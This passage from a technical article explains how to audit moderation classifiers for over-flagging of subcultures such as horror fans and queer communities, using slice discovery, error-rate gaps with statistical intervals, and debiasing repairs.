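Each gradient ∇*L* is the direction in which an example pulls the model's weights, and *H* describes the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. Listing the influence of every training example on every test example would be unwieldy, so the method compresses each example into an influence embedding, typically of 100 numbers. Multiplying two embeddings entry by entry and adding the results approximates the influence of one example on the other. A standard clustering algorithm then groups the test examples by their embeddings.

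A simplified version, which considers only the model's last layer, shows what brings two texts together. Their similarity is

(*y* − *p*)ᵀ(*y*′ − *p*′) × *x*ᵀ*x*′

where *y* is the correct label, *p* the predicted probabilities and *x* the model's representation of the text. Take two benign reviews that both score 0.9 for harm. For each, *y* − *p* is (0.9, −0.9), so the first factor is 1.62. If the second review had scored 0.1, the factor would be 0.18. For a missed threat that scored 0.1, it would be −1.62. Reviews with similar content and similar errors therefore end up together, and missed threats end up elsewhere even if they contain the same words.

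The method can also trace a slice back to its "opponents", the training examples that most increased the loss on it. In one experiment, the researchers added a visual mark to every training X-ray from one age group and left the test X-rays unmarked. The method found the resulting errors, and about 80% of the worst slice's opponents were training images with the mark. For a slice of horror reviews, the opponents might be real threats containing "gut", or film posts that annotators had labelled as violence. These two causes need different fixes, and the flagged reviews and their scores wouldn't show which one was responsible. A person still has to work out which feature of the opponents caused the errors, and the analysis requires the model's weights and training data.

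Wang and colleagues also tried the method on a BERT model that sorted news stories into four topics. The method found a slice of 45 business stories that the model had labelled "world", perhaps because they named countries. The model's accuracy on this slice was 0%, but it may have correctly classified other business stories that named countries. Those stories would have had different gradients and probably landed in another group. When a method uses errors to form groups, the error rate within a group overstates the error rate for the kind of text the group seems to represent.

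### Putting a slice into words

*DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) clusters a text classifier's validation examples by meaning and keeps the clusters with above-average error rates. One language model describes what the examples in a cluster share. A second model checks whether the description fits each example inside the cluster and examples outside it, and the first uses the results to revise the description. The two models repeat this until the description fits more than 80% of the examples inside and less than 20% of those outside, or until they have done five rounds.

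The researchers tested DISCERN on questions, news stories and tweets about COVID, but not on toxicity. In a study with 24 participants, people who read the descriptions correctly judged whether new examples belonged to an error-prone cluster 79.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for people who saw sample texts instead. This suggests that the descriptions help people recognise a slice, but the study did not test whether they identify the reason for the errors.

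Other methods produce shorter explanations. *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for finding a small set of word combinations that distinguish a classifier's wrong predictions from its right ones. An auditor would learn more from a combination such as "gut" with "sequel" than from either word alone.

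Concept-based methods are meant to explain groups of errors in terms of the model's own reasoning. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that first predicts human-readable concepts and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. It finds the concepts that most affect the model's wrong answers, clusters the errors by their scores on those concepts, and describes each cluster by the concepts that most determine membership. It also ranks the clusters, since some contain only noise.

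In a set of bird photographs, land birds usually appeared against land and water birds against water. The model still classified about 80% of land birds against water correctly, so the background alone did not explain its errors. One slice of errors arose when the background was water and the model also misjudged the bird's size. In other slices, the model recognised every concept but still gave the wrong label, typically because the combination of concepts was rare in training.

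A moderation model could use concepts such as "violent verb", "fictional victim" and "real target". If it recognised the first two in a horror review and still flagged the review, the auditor would suspect that training had included too few harmless examples of that combination. But Konforti and colleagues tested their method only on images, and it requires a list of concepts that covers the causes of error. An auditor whose list lacked "casual meet-up of kink enthusiasts" could not use it to explain why a classifier flags "munch".

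### Asking an annotator which errors belong together

Automatic clustering may group errors in ways that make no sense to a person. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) adds an annotator to the process. It uses active learning, as OpenAI's moderation team did, but the annotator confirms whether each selected example belongs to the slice. The most effective strategies selected examples whose membership in the slice was uncertain.

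The researchers tried this on Jigsaw's toxicity data, using the internal representations of Llama 3.1 8B. For a slice called "disagree", based on reactions to the comments, the best version reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 (2%) of the 12,504 available labels. A simpler classifier using sparse autoencoder features reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels. Identity slices such as "female" and "christian" were easier, and a few hundred labels were enough for high accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the clearer word cues in these slices.

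These figures measure how well the program recognised members of a slice, and are hard to interpret without knowing how common each slice was. If four fifths of the comments were not in the "disagree" slice, a program that always output "no" would be 80% accurate. The experiment also did not test whether a toxicity classifier made more mistakes on "disagree" comments than on others.

More importantly, the slices already existed in the dataset, and its labels stood in for an annotator who knew exactly what to look for. An auditor of an unfamiliar community has to notice a pattern before confirming it. Someone shown two wrongly flagged invitations to a munch might take one for a post about food and the other for spam, and say they have nothing in common. The technique looks most useful after a community member has spotted the first few examples and wants to find the rest with little effort.

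### Whether people draw the right conclusions

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested what people learn from discovered slices. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of photographs in which a model was supposed to detect objects such as trains or broccoli. Some groups came from Domino, some from another method called PlaneSpot, and some were random selections of errors. For each group, the students described the kind of picture they thought the model did badly on.

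The researchers then collected pictures that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those pictures was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on pictures of the object in general. 73% of the descriptions based on Domino were correct, compared with 49% of those based on PlaneSpot and 35% of those based on random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

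Descriptions that fitted most of the pictures in a slice were no more likely to be correct. When a student's description fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures shown, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two methods. As with the business stories, this is probably because the methods pick out the errors within a group and leave out the successes. Twenty wrongly flagged horror reviews could suggest a problem with horror even if the classifier had correctly passed two thousand others.

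Three students saw each slice, and for 75% of the slices from the two methods, at least one student described something different from the others. Broccoli and trains are familiar to everyone, so people might well agree less about a subculture's posts. A horror fan could describe a slice as "jokes about practical effects" while an engineer describes the same slice as "graphic violence".

### An audit of horror reviews

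In a hypothetical audit, an operator uses a classifier to enforce a rule against threats. The auditor has 20,000 posts that reviewers familiar with film forums have labelled benign. The classifier flags 600 of them, a false positive rate of 3%.

The auditor clusters all 20,000 posts, not just the false positives, so that error rates can be compared across clusters. One cluster of 240 posts stands out because 96 of them (40%) were flagged. To find out what the cluster is about, the auditor adapts a word comparison from *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026). That method, which is for medical images, takes a word's average weight in the errors and subtracts its average weight in correctly classified cases of the same class. The auditor uses the share of posts containing each word instead of the average weight.

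Which words look suspicious depends on which correctly classified posts the flagged posts are compared with. "Film" looks highly suspicious when the comparison uses all the benign posts that the classifier passed, because it appears in 70% of the flagged posts and 5% of those. But it also appears in 68% of the passed posts in this cluster, so it probably isn't causing the errors. "Gut" remains a possible cause because it appears in 63% of the cluster's flagged posts and 15% of its passed ones.

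A language model then generates the description "posts about films", which fits 95% of the cluster and 6% of the other posts. These rates would easily satisfy DISCERN's thresholds. But 6% of the 19,760 other posts is about 1,190, compared with 228 in the cluster, so more than four fifths of the posts that fit the description are outside the cluster. The auditor narrows the description to "horror fans describing or praising a killing in a film", which fits 85% of the cluster and 0.5% of the other posts.

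The next step is to check the result on new posts. People who cannot see the classifier's scores collect posts that fit the description, without searching for "gut", and reviewers confirm that the posts are benign. For comparison, the collectors also gather posts in which comedy fans describe a favourite scene.

| Posts | Benign posts | Flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cluster | 240 | 96 | 40% |
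| New horror posts | 400 | 72 | 18% |
| New comedy posts | 400 | 10 | 2.5% |

The rate for horror falls from 40% to 18%, which is the figure to report. A fall is expected if the original cluster contained more than its share of errors. The new rate is still about seven times the rate for comedy, so the problem is real and isn't a general difficulty with film talk. The auditor can replace "gut" in the new posts to see how much of the problem that word explains, and a developer with access to the training data can look for the slice's opponents.

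### When the search fails

Slice discovery can find only errors that are in the data. If one benign post in 5,000 came from a kink forum, the auditor's 20,000 posts would include about four of them. Even if the classifier flagged all four, they would hardly form a cluster. The auditor would need 250,000 posts to expect 50 from the forum, or would have to collect posts from it directly. Eyuboglu and colleagues similarly warn that a tool like Domino can give developers a false sense of security, since the model may be failing on slices the tool did not recover.

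Slice discovery can also miss a community whose posts are in the data but scattered across the embedding space. A general text model might place invitations to a munch near restaurant reviews, where a few false positives would be hard to notice among thousands of correct decisions. The classifier's own embeddings might keep the invitations together if the classifier had learned to associate "munch" with harm.

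Wrong labels can hide a slice, just as they could hide a community's slang from Twitter's keyword audit, and they can also create one. If someone labelled a whole forum benign without reading it, correct flags on real threats there would look like over-flagging. Wang and colleagues found a slice that wrong labels may have created. Their news classifier was only 3% accurate on 139 stories that it classified as business, most of which were labelled science and technology. Many were about technology companies' products and profits, and the researchers suspected that the labels were wrong. An auditor should therefore have knowledgeable people relabel part of any suspicious slice, along with some flagged posts that the original annotators had called harmful.

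A search through many clusters will turn up some that look bad by chance, and someone reading them would probably still find a theme. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of benign posts entirely at random, and an auditor divides 10,000 benign posts into 200 clusters of 50. A typical cluster has two or three flagged posts. The probability that a particular cluster has seven or more, a rate of at least 14%, is about 1.2%, but the probability that at least one of the 200 does is about 91%.

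Ravuru and Srivastava guarded against this in their search for text patterns. They rechecked patterns on a second part of the data and used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which makes the test for each pattern stricter to limit the expected share of false discoveries. In one set of human preference data, none of 95 candidate patterns passed. But their patterns had to be short programs, so the search could not detect a broad topic such as horror. For a slice described in words, an auditor can guard against the same problem by testing the description on new posts. If the errors were random, 50 new posts matching the description would have only a 1.2% chance of containing seven or more flags, because the auditor would be testing one group chosen in advance instead of the worst of 200.

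## Comparing error rates across communities

An auditor who already has a community in mind can compare the classifier's error rate on that community's posts with its error rate on everyone else's. Because the auditor picks the group before looking at the errors, the choice doesn't inflate the measured error rate. It can when the auditor finds a group by searching for posts the classifier gets wrong.

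### The gap and its margin of error

Suppose the auditor collects 400 benign posts from a horror forum and 10,000 benign posts from the rest of the platform. The classifier flags 40 of the forum posts and 200 of the others. The false positive gap is the difference between the two false positive rates:

40 / 400 − 200 / 10,000 = 10% − 2% = 8 percentage points

A different sample of posts would have given a slightly different gap. The usual standard error for a difference between two proportions is

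√(0.10 × 0.90 / 400 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000) ≈ 0.015

or 1.5 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 11 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 400 forum posts. Another 10,000 posts from elsewhere would barely narrow the interval, but 1,200 more from the forum would roughly halve its width.

The formula treats every post as independent. If one fan wrote 25 of the 40 flagged posts, the true uncertainty would be larger, and the gap might reflect that fan's style more than the forum's.

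The false negative gap applies the same calculation to the share of harmful texts that the classifier misses. If it misses 5 of 50 threats on the forum (10%) and 40 of 200 elsewhere (20%), the gap is −10 points, with an interval from about −20 to 0. This interval is much wider because threats are rare and the auditor found only 50 on the forum.

A classifier satisfies equalized odds when both gaps are zero. Neither gap is zero for the invented classifier, because it removes forum members' harmless posts more often than other people's but also protects forum members better from threats.

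### Shifted scores and poor ranking

Both gaps depend on the threshold, so an operator could close them by raising it until the classifier flagged nothing. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposes measures that do not depend on a threshold. Three of them are versions of AUC, the probability that a random harmful text scores above a random benign one. They differ in where the two texts come from.

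| Measure | Harmful text from | Benign text from | What a low value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | The community | The community | Poor ranking of the community's own texts |
| BPSN AUC | Everyone else | The community | Benign community texts score too high |
| BNSP AUC | The community | Everyone else | Harmful community texts score too low |

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", where "positive" means harmful and the background is everyone outside the community. BNSP reverses the two.

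A classifier might score all film reviews on the horror forum at 0.7 and all threats there at 0.9, while scoring benign posts elsewhere at 0.1 and threats elsewhere at 0.6. The subgroup AUC is 1, because every forum threat scores higher than every forum review. But the BPSN AUC is 0, because every forum review scores higher than every threat from elsewhere. A threshold of 0.5 would flag all the reviews, and one of 0.8 would miss all the outside threats. The classifier still separates threats from reviews within the forum, but its scores there are shifted upwards.

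If the forum's reviews and threats were instead scored at random between 0.7 and 0.9, the subgroup AUC would be about 0.5. Even a threshold set just for the forum could not separate them.

Simulations by Borkan and colleagues show the same contrast. A large upward shift in the subgroup's scores left the subgroup AUC at 1.0 but lowered the BPSN AUC to 0.76. Poor ranking within the subgroup lowered the subgroup AUC to 0.93, while the other two AUCs stayed at 0.99.

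A smaller shift can escape all three measures if the community's benign texts still score below everyone's harmful ones. To detect it, the researchers compared benign texts with benign texts:

average equality gap = P(benign community text scores above benign background text) − 0.5

The gap is 0 if neither group tends to score higher and 0.5 if the community's text always scores higher. A second version makes the same comparison for harmful texts. In a simulation with a small shift, both gaps were 0.42, although no AUC fell below 0.99. None of the measures detected a group whose scores were only more spread out, as long as the scores of its benign and harmful texts did not overlap.

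Borkan and colleagues also tested two versions of Perspective on 77,000 template sentences. The first version could separate toxic sentences containing "gay" or "homosexual" from harmless ones containing the same word, with a subgroup AUC of 0.98 for both words. But its BPSN AUC was 0.57 for "gay" and 0.43 for "homosexual". The 0.43 means that a harmless sentence with "homosexual" scored above a toxic sentence about another group more often than not.

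In the later version, these two figures rose to 0.84 and 0.91, but the average equality gap for harmless sentences with "gay" fell only from 0.48 to 0.47. Harmless sentences with the word still scored higher than most other harmless sentences, but fewer of them scored above toxic ones.

The templates made the first version look better at ranking comments than it was. On short real comments that mentioned gay people, its scores for toxic and non-toxic comments overlapped almost completely.

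### Deciding who belongs to a subculture

Borkan and colleagues grouped the real comments by the identities they mentioned, not by who wrote them. Anyone can write a comment about gay people. An auditor who wants to know how a classifier treats horror fans needs posts by horror fans, but platforms seldom record which users are horror fans. The auditor has to identify them by forum, tag, vocabulary or self-description, and each of these distorts the group differently.

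*Suum Cuique* (Khalid, Rusert and Srinivasan, 2022) used comments from subreddits for five communities: Native American, Hispanic, Hawaiian, South Asian and African American. For each community, the researchers trained a BERT model to distinguish its comments from those of the other four. A text's alignment score is the model's confidence that the text came from that community, and the researchers called a text highly aligned if it scored at least 0.85. In a separate validation set, between 52% and 64% of each community's own comments met that cutoff. Overlap was largest between the African American and South Asian forums, where 14% of one group's comments and 21% of the other's were highly aligned with the wrong model.

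The method assumes that communities discourage language they find offensive, so a text that closely resembles a community's ordinary talk is unlikely to offend its members. Among the comments a good classifier flags, those with higher harm scores should therefore have lower alignment scores. Khalid and colleagues tested this for Perspective and two other classifiers. Only 3 of the 15 combinations of classifier and community came close to the expected pattern, and all three classifiers did worst on the African American forums.

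The researchers then applied the models to ten sets of texts that annotators had labelled as hateful, offensive, sexist or otherwise unacceptable. In one set of tweets labelled sexist, 45.5% were highly aligned with the African American model. In a set of Gab posts labelled hateful, 25.4% were highly aligned with the South Asian model.

An abusive post can also resemble a community's ordinary talk, so these percentages are not false positive rates. The figures may also be high because each model was trained to distinguish one community from only four others. A casual tweet full of swearing might fit the African American model only because it looked even less like the other four forums.

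Khalid and colleagues assumed that language typical of a community is acceptable to its members, and a small check gave this mixed support. They selected comments that closely matched a community's typical language but that classifiers had confidently flagged, and asked two members of that community to judge them. Both South Asian readers rejected the flag for 60 of 78 comments. Both African American readers rejected it for 27 of 80 and agreed with it for 31, so typical language was not a reliable sign of acceptable language in that community.

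Khalid and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to internet subcultures, but they did not test it on any. A model trained on a horror forum would learn that "entrails" is ordinary there, but if the regulars routinely abused newcomers, it would learn that the abuse was ordinary too. The forum would also be an imperfect sample of horror fans, since it includes visitors and trolls and leaves out fans who post only elsewhere. If moderators had deleted the worst posts, the sample would be milder than what members write.

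An auditor can use tags to identify horror fans on a general site, but writers choose tags with an audience in mind. If a site hid posts tagged "kink", the people most worried about losing their posts would stop using the tag, and the auditor would miss some of the posts that mattered most.

Identifying a community by its vocabulary is easy but risks circular reasoning, because the classifier may be reacting to the same words. Suppose 100 of the 400 benign posts on a horror forum contain "gut", and the classifier flags 34 of those and 6 of the other 300. An auditor who identified horror fans by that word would report a false positive rate of 34%, when the rate for the whole forum is 10%. The forum's posts without the word have a rate of 2%, the same as the rest of the platform. Searching the whole platform for "gut" would also return posts by anglers about cleaning fish.

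Self-description is the closest thing to a record of who belongs to a community. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) started with 3 million tweets by about 3,000 people whose profiles listed non-binary pronouns. From these, they selected tweets that used a slur in a possibly harmless way and that Detoxify had scored as highly toxic. They turned the tweets into 109 templates, filled them with eight different slurs, and asked six transgender and non-binary annotators to judge the results. When a text contained signs that its author belonged to the group the slur targets, every large language model they tested had an F1 score of 0.24 or less.

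That is a poor result, but it doesn't measure a gap in error rates, because F1 also falls when few of a group's texts are harmful. It also doesn't describe the 3,000 people's tweets in general, because the researchers chose tweets that another classifier had already scored as toxic.

Self-description also leaves out people who keep their membership private, as members of a kink community may have good reason to do. Those who disclose it may write differently from those who don't. An auditor can reduce some of these distortions by repeating the comparison with a second definition of membership. An 8-point gap on the forum would be more convincing if self-described horror fans elsewhere on the platform had a similar gap.

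### Comparing accounts without labelling their posts

Labelling posts takes time, so some researchers have compared the scores of whole accounts instead. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, used Perspective to score tweets by prominent drag queens in the United States. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts received higher toxicity scores than those of white nationalists.

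*Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance* (Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues, 2022) repeats one example from the study, a drag queen's congratulations to a friend: "So proud of this bitch. Love seeing you on @AmericanIdol." Linguists call this mock impoliteness, the use of rude words in a setting that cancels the insult. It can help queer people strengthen friendships and prepare for real abuse.

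The study's close reading of tweets supports its claim that Perspective misread some playful insults. The comparison of accounts is weaker evidence, because an account's average score combines what its owner writes with how the classifier treats it. If a fifth of someone's tweets are real insults scoring 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the average is 0.26. Someone who insults no one but whose tweets all score 0.26 has the same average. Only labels on individual tweets can distinguish these cases, so the comparison cannot give a false positive rate for either group.

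The low scores for white nationalists are also not necessarily mistakes, because Perspective defines toxicity in terms of rudeness, and people can express racist views politely. The comparison is good evidence against using a toxicity score to decide which accounts are hateful, but an operator who only wanted to remove rude comments would need different evidence to judge whether the score works.

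Labels would not settle every case either. Díaz and colleagues point out that someone new to drag might mistake mock impoliteness for malice, and that strangers on Twitter can see jokes meant for friends.

### Comparing many communities at once

In an audit of dozens of communities, the difference between the highest and lowest error rates draws readers' attention but can be misleading. Even if a classifier treats every community identically, luck will make some look better than others. To show this, Sabadin and colleagues simulated communities that all had a true error rate of 10% and calculated the average gap between the highest and lowest observed rates, in percentage points.

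| Cases per community | 2 communities | 10 communities | 20 communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.7 | 12.9 | 15.5 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 9.2 | 11.1 |
| 400 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 5.6 |

An auditor who tested ten forums with 100 benign posts each could therefore expect a gap of about 9 points even if the classifier had the same underlying error rate on every forum. The 8-point gap for the horror forum is more convincing because the auditor chose that forum in advance and compared it with a single large group.

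Resampling the data many times is the usual way to put an interval around the gap between the highest and lowest error rates, but it fails here because that gap can never be negative. In simulations with no true gap, the interval never included zero. When the true gap was 10 points, intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time did so only 64% to 76% of the time.

Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead. The auditor shuffles the classifier's right and wrong decisions among the communities thousands of times, keeping the number of cases in each community the same. After each shuffle, the auditor records the gap in error rates. If the real gap is no larger than most of the shuffled ones, chance could explain it. When several cases come from one template or author, the auditor must keep them together in each shuffle.

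They also recommend reporting a Wilson interval for each community's error rate, since it works well for small samples. For example, if a classifier flags none of a forum's 50 benign posts, the interval still extends to about 7%. They calculate that detecting one community whose error rate is 10 points above a baseline of 10% takes about 200 cases per community, and that detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800.

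They applied these methods to languages, which are only an analogy for subcultures. They tested five systems (a word list, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard) in eleven languages, using cases from HateCheck and its multilingual version. In each language, they measured how well each system ranked implicit hate above harmless cases that resemble hate, such as posts quoting it to condemn it. Implicit hate here contains no slurs, swearing or explicit insults.

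They compared the result with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers who labelled the same cases. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was reliably worse than the native speakers, by 6 to 55 percentage points. In English, for example, PolyGuard had an AUC of 0.87, while the annotators' balanced accuracy was 0.99. The English test set contains only cases on which most annotators agreed, which makes the human standard unusually high. But when English is excluded, the system was still reliably worse in 46 of the remaining 50 combinations.

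Three of the four exceptions were the guard models in French. The French annotators had labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless cases as hateful, so the models had an easier standard to meet. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch, where the difference was just small enough to be due to chance.

The larger guard models ranked cases much better than the small one in nine languages, with an average AUC of 0.81 compared with 0.65. In Arabic and Hindi, they were barely better than the small one, and their AUC stayed between 0.54 and 0.59. An average over all eleven languages would have hidden this difference.

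The Hindi results also show why false positive rates can be misleading on their own. The Hindi in the test set is in Latin letters, which is how many people write it online. The table gives the percentage of harmless cases each system flagged and the percentage of implicit hate it missed, in that order.

| System | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7 / 60.7 | 4.3 / 100 | 0.0 / 100 |
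| Toxicity classifier | 51.8 / 42.1 | 43.9 / 51.7 | 57.7 / 18.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3 / 15.0 | 43.4 / 49.7 | 22.7 / 72.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26.2 / 8.6 | 28.7 / 63.4 | 19.9 / 77.1 |
| PolyGuard | 60.7 / 0.7 | 69.0 / 15.9 | 56.7 / 40.0 |

The word list never flagged a harmless Hindi case, because its Hindi entries are in a different script from the test cases and matched nothing. All three guard models also had their lowest false positive rate in Hindi, but they missed more hate in Hindi than in any other language. False positive rates alone would make these systems seem to treat Hindi speakers best. Similarly, a classifier that had never encountered a kink community's slang could look just as fair to that community while missing threats written in that slang.

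Sabadin and colleagues also argue that PolyGuard treats Arabic speakers badly in both ways, since it flagged more harmless cases in Arabic than in any other language and missed more hate than in any language except Hindi. The evidence is stronger for missed hate than for over-flagging. PolyGuard's false positive rates differed by 12.3 points between the best and worst languages, close to the 12.6 points expected from chance alone in the permutation test. For missed hate, the gap was 39.3 points, compared with an expected 12.7.

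All three authors have ties to Tuteliq, a company developing the kind of moderation they favour, which judges messages by what they do instead of which words they contain. They tested five existing systems, none of them Tuteliq's, and released the output for every case so that others can check the figures. The results are evidence that those five systems have weaknesses, but not that the proposed alternative would do better.

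### When community members disagree

Every error rate in these comparisons depends on someone's decision about which texts are benign. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that their measures assume reliable labels. Sap and colleagues showed that annotators judge a text differently when they know its dialect. An obvious remedy is to ask members of the community, but this produces a single correct answer only if they agree.

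In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with slurs that some of their targets have reclaimed. They selected 100 texts for each of three words: an anti-gay slur, the n-word and "bitch". LGBTQIA+, Black and women annotators judged the texts for the word associated with their own community. The annotators said whether each use was derogatory, whom it targeted, and whether they would want a moderation system to report it as hate speech.

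The researchers measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Across all the questions, alpha was 0.15 for the anti-gay slur, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for "bitch". Annotators agreed most about whether a use was derogatory, but alpha for that question never exceeded 0.33. Alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20 for whether to report a post by a member of the community.

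Some disagreement came from unclear texts. Two annotators labelled a joke about wanting "a lemonade moment" differently because only one recognised the reference to Beyoncé. Other texts used "bitch" for a dog or the anti-gay slur for a cigarette. Personal history also contributed to the disagreement. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the anti-gay slur, which they associated with gay men who are not trans.

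The study has only 21 completed sets of annotations, from people who were recruited through groups for AI researchers and received no training. Alpha can also be low when nearly everyone gives the same answer, because the agreement expected by chance is then high. These figures are therefore imprecise estimates of how divided the three communities are, but they are still good reason to doubt that a few members can supply the correct label for everyone. They also weaken comparisons that treat a community's majority label as the truth.

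A classifier's measured error can also depend on who annotators assume wrote a post. For posts containing the n-word, Perspective's score for attacks on identity differed by an average of 0.42 from the share of annotators who would report the post if its author were Black, but by only 0.14 if the author were an outsider. Perspective scored the same text in both comparisons, so a large part of its apparent error depended on the author annotators imagined. Chance and colleagues nevertheless oppose having moderation systems predict authors' identities, because they believe this would support surveillance.

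Disagreement among labellers can considerably change the size of a gap. Suppose three members of the horror forum had labelled each post, and the auditor had counted a post as benign if at least two of them said it was. All three agreed on 300 of the 400 benign posts, and the classifier flagged 12 of those. The other 28 flagged posts were among the 100 on which one member disagreed.

If the auditor counts only the unanimous posts, the forum's false positive rate falls from 10% to 4% (12 / 300). If the rate elsewhere stays at 2% under the same stricter rule, the gap shrinks from 8 points to 2, and its 95% interval just includes zero. The auditor should report both figures, because collecting more posts would make each more precise but wouldn't settle which posts should count as benign.

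## Whether retraining and data changes remove the associations

An audit can suggest that a word association causes a classifier's false positives, and a repair can test that diagnosis. If the association between "gut" and the harmful label causes the errors on a horror forum, weakening it should reduce false positives on new forum posts. The repaired classifier should also miss no more threats than before, since flagging less of everything would reduce false positives too. Finally, the repair should work better than a similar untargeted change, which is why Dixon and colleagues compared their chosen Wikipedia passages with random ones.

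No one appears to have published a test of whether retraining or data changes remove false associations with horror or fetish vocabulary, so the evidence comes mainly from tests on group names, swear words and dialect.

### Masking, swapped words and logit pairing

Garg and colleagues, who proposed the counterfactual gap, also tried three ways of closing it. Masking replaces every listed group name with the same placeholder, so the classifier can't tell which group a comment mentions. Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of the training comments with the names swapped and the labels unchanged. Logit pairing adds a penalty to the training loss whenever a swap changes the classifier's output:

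total loss = Σ *J*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + λ Σ mean of |*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)|

Here *J* is the ordinary loss for giving text *x* the score *f*(*x*) when its label is *y*, *g* is the score expressed as log-odds, *x*′ is a copy of *x* with one word swapped, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the invented doll example, "macabre" scored 0.71 and "antique" 0.08, which are log-odds of 0.90 and −2.44. With λ = 1, the penalty for this pair adds 3.34 to the loss, while the ordinary loss for the wrong "macabre" score adds 1.24.

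The researchers repaired the classifier for 35 group terms and left out others to test whether the improvement would extend to them. The table shows the average gap on short, harmless comments.

| Method | Terms in the repair | Terms kept back |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Masking | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

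Masking always closes the gap for listed terms, but both scores can end up wrong. The score for "Some people are gay" fell from 0.98 to 0.61, while the score for "Some people are straight" rose from 0.02 to 0.61. At a threshold of 0.5, the system would flag both. The strongest logit pairing gave both sentences 0.14.

Logit pairing removed nearly all of the gap for listed terms but only about a sixth of it for unlisted terms. This seriously limits its use for a subculture whose vocabulary keeps changing. A developer who corrected the association for "macabre" this year would have to repeat the audit and retraining when horror fans adopted another adjective next year. New slang could be even harder to correct, because the classifier may never have seen it in training.

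The repair also made the classifier miss some real abuse. Among toxic comments that named a group, the classifier with the strongest pairing missed 83 that the original had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 were asymmetric cases, in which the particular group named helped make the comment toxic. Overall AUC barely differed between methods (0.962 to 0.964), so a developer who checked only AUC would not have noticed the additional misses.

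Restricting the penalty to harmless comments did not solve the problem. The gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because training had made the classifier's internal representations of the group names nearly alike. If a developer paired "gut" with "hug" in film reviews, the classifier might likewise stop distinguishing "I will gut you" from "I will hug you". Logit pairing is better suited to "macabre", which has no bearing on whether a message is a threat.

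### OpenAI's synthetic examples

Markov and colleagues tried to teach OpenAI's model that a group name and a negative adjective are hateful only together. They wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled them with either a group, which made a hateful example, or an object such as "black blanket", which made a safe one.

Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples to about 90,000 public ones raised the model's average precision on hate from 0.417 to 0.551. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds. It measures how well the model ranks hateful texts in general, so the increase is only indirect evidence that the model relied less on group names.

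The benefit did not extend to every category. Average precision rose from 0.490 to 0.532 for violence but fell from 0.165 to 0.093 for extremely graphic violence, the category closest to gory fiction. When the team added 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's own traffic, average precision rose to 0.843 for hate and 0.443 for extremely graphic violence. Real examples from the setting where the model would be used therefore improved average precision much more than the synthetic ones did.

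The team also reported that balanced templates had not fully eliminated the bias. The word "gay" could still raise the hate score, and "her" could still raise the sexual score. The model got worse when the researchers generated twice as many texts as they had in their training set and took each label from the prompt instead of from a person.

### Automatic debiasing

Methods that reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts had worked well on other language tasks, so Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tried them on toxicity detection in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 86,000 labelled tweets and compared two approaches.

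Debiased training pairs the main classifier with a simple one whose only input is swear words or other listed terms. The simple classifier already accounts for what those words predict, so training puts less pressure on the main one to learn it. The researchers discard the simple classifier after training. Data filtering instead keeps a third of the training tweets, for example those that were hardest for a model to classify, in the hope that these contain fewer false associations.

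| Training data or method | Accuracy | False positive rate, tweets with swear words | False positive rate, tweets naming minorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 94.2% | 64.7% | 10.2% |
| Debiased training for swear words | 89.7% | 43.7% | 14.0% |
| Random third | 94.1% | 67.2% | 9.3% |
| Hardest third | 94.5% | 62.0% | 6.3% |
| Easiest third | 94.0% | 60.3% | 5.9% |

Debiased training had the largest effect on swear words, but it lowered accuracy and increased errors on tweets naming minorities. Weakening one association apparently made the classifier rely more on another.

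The results for the easiest third of the tweets fit the diagnosis least well. Swear words correlated more strongly with the toxic label in those tweets than in the full collection (0.77 against 0.67), yet the classifier trained on them wrongly flagged fewer harmless tweets with swear words than the one trained on the full collection. This may be partly because it was a weaker detector, since its F1 on tweets naming minorities fell from 89.8% to 86.8%. Still, a developer can't assume that the correlation in the data determines the error rate.

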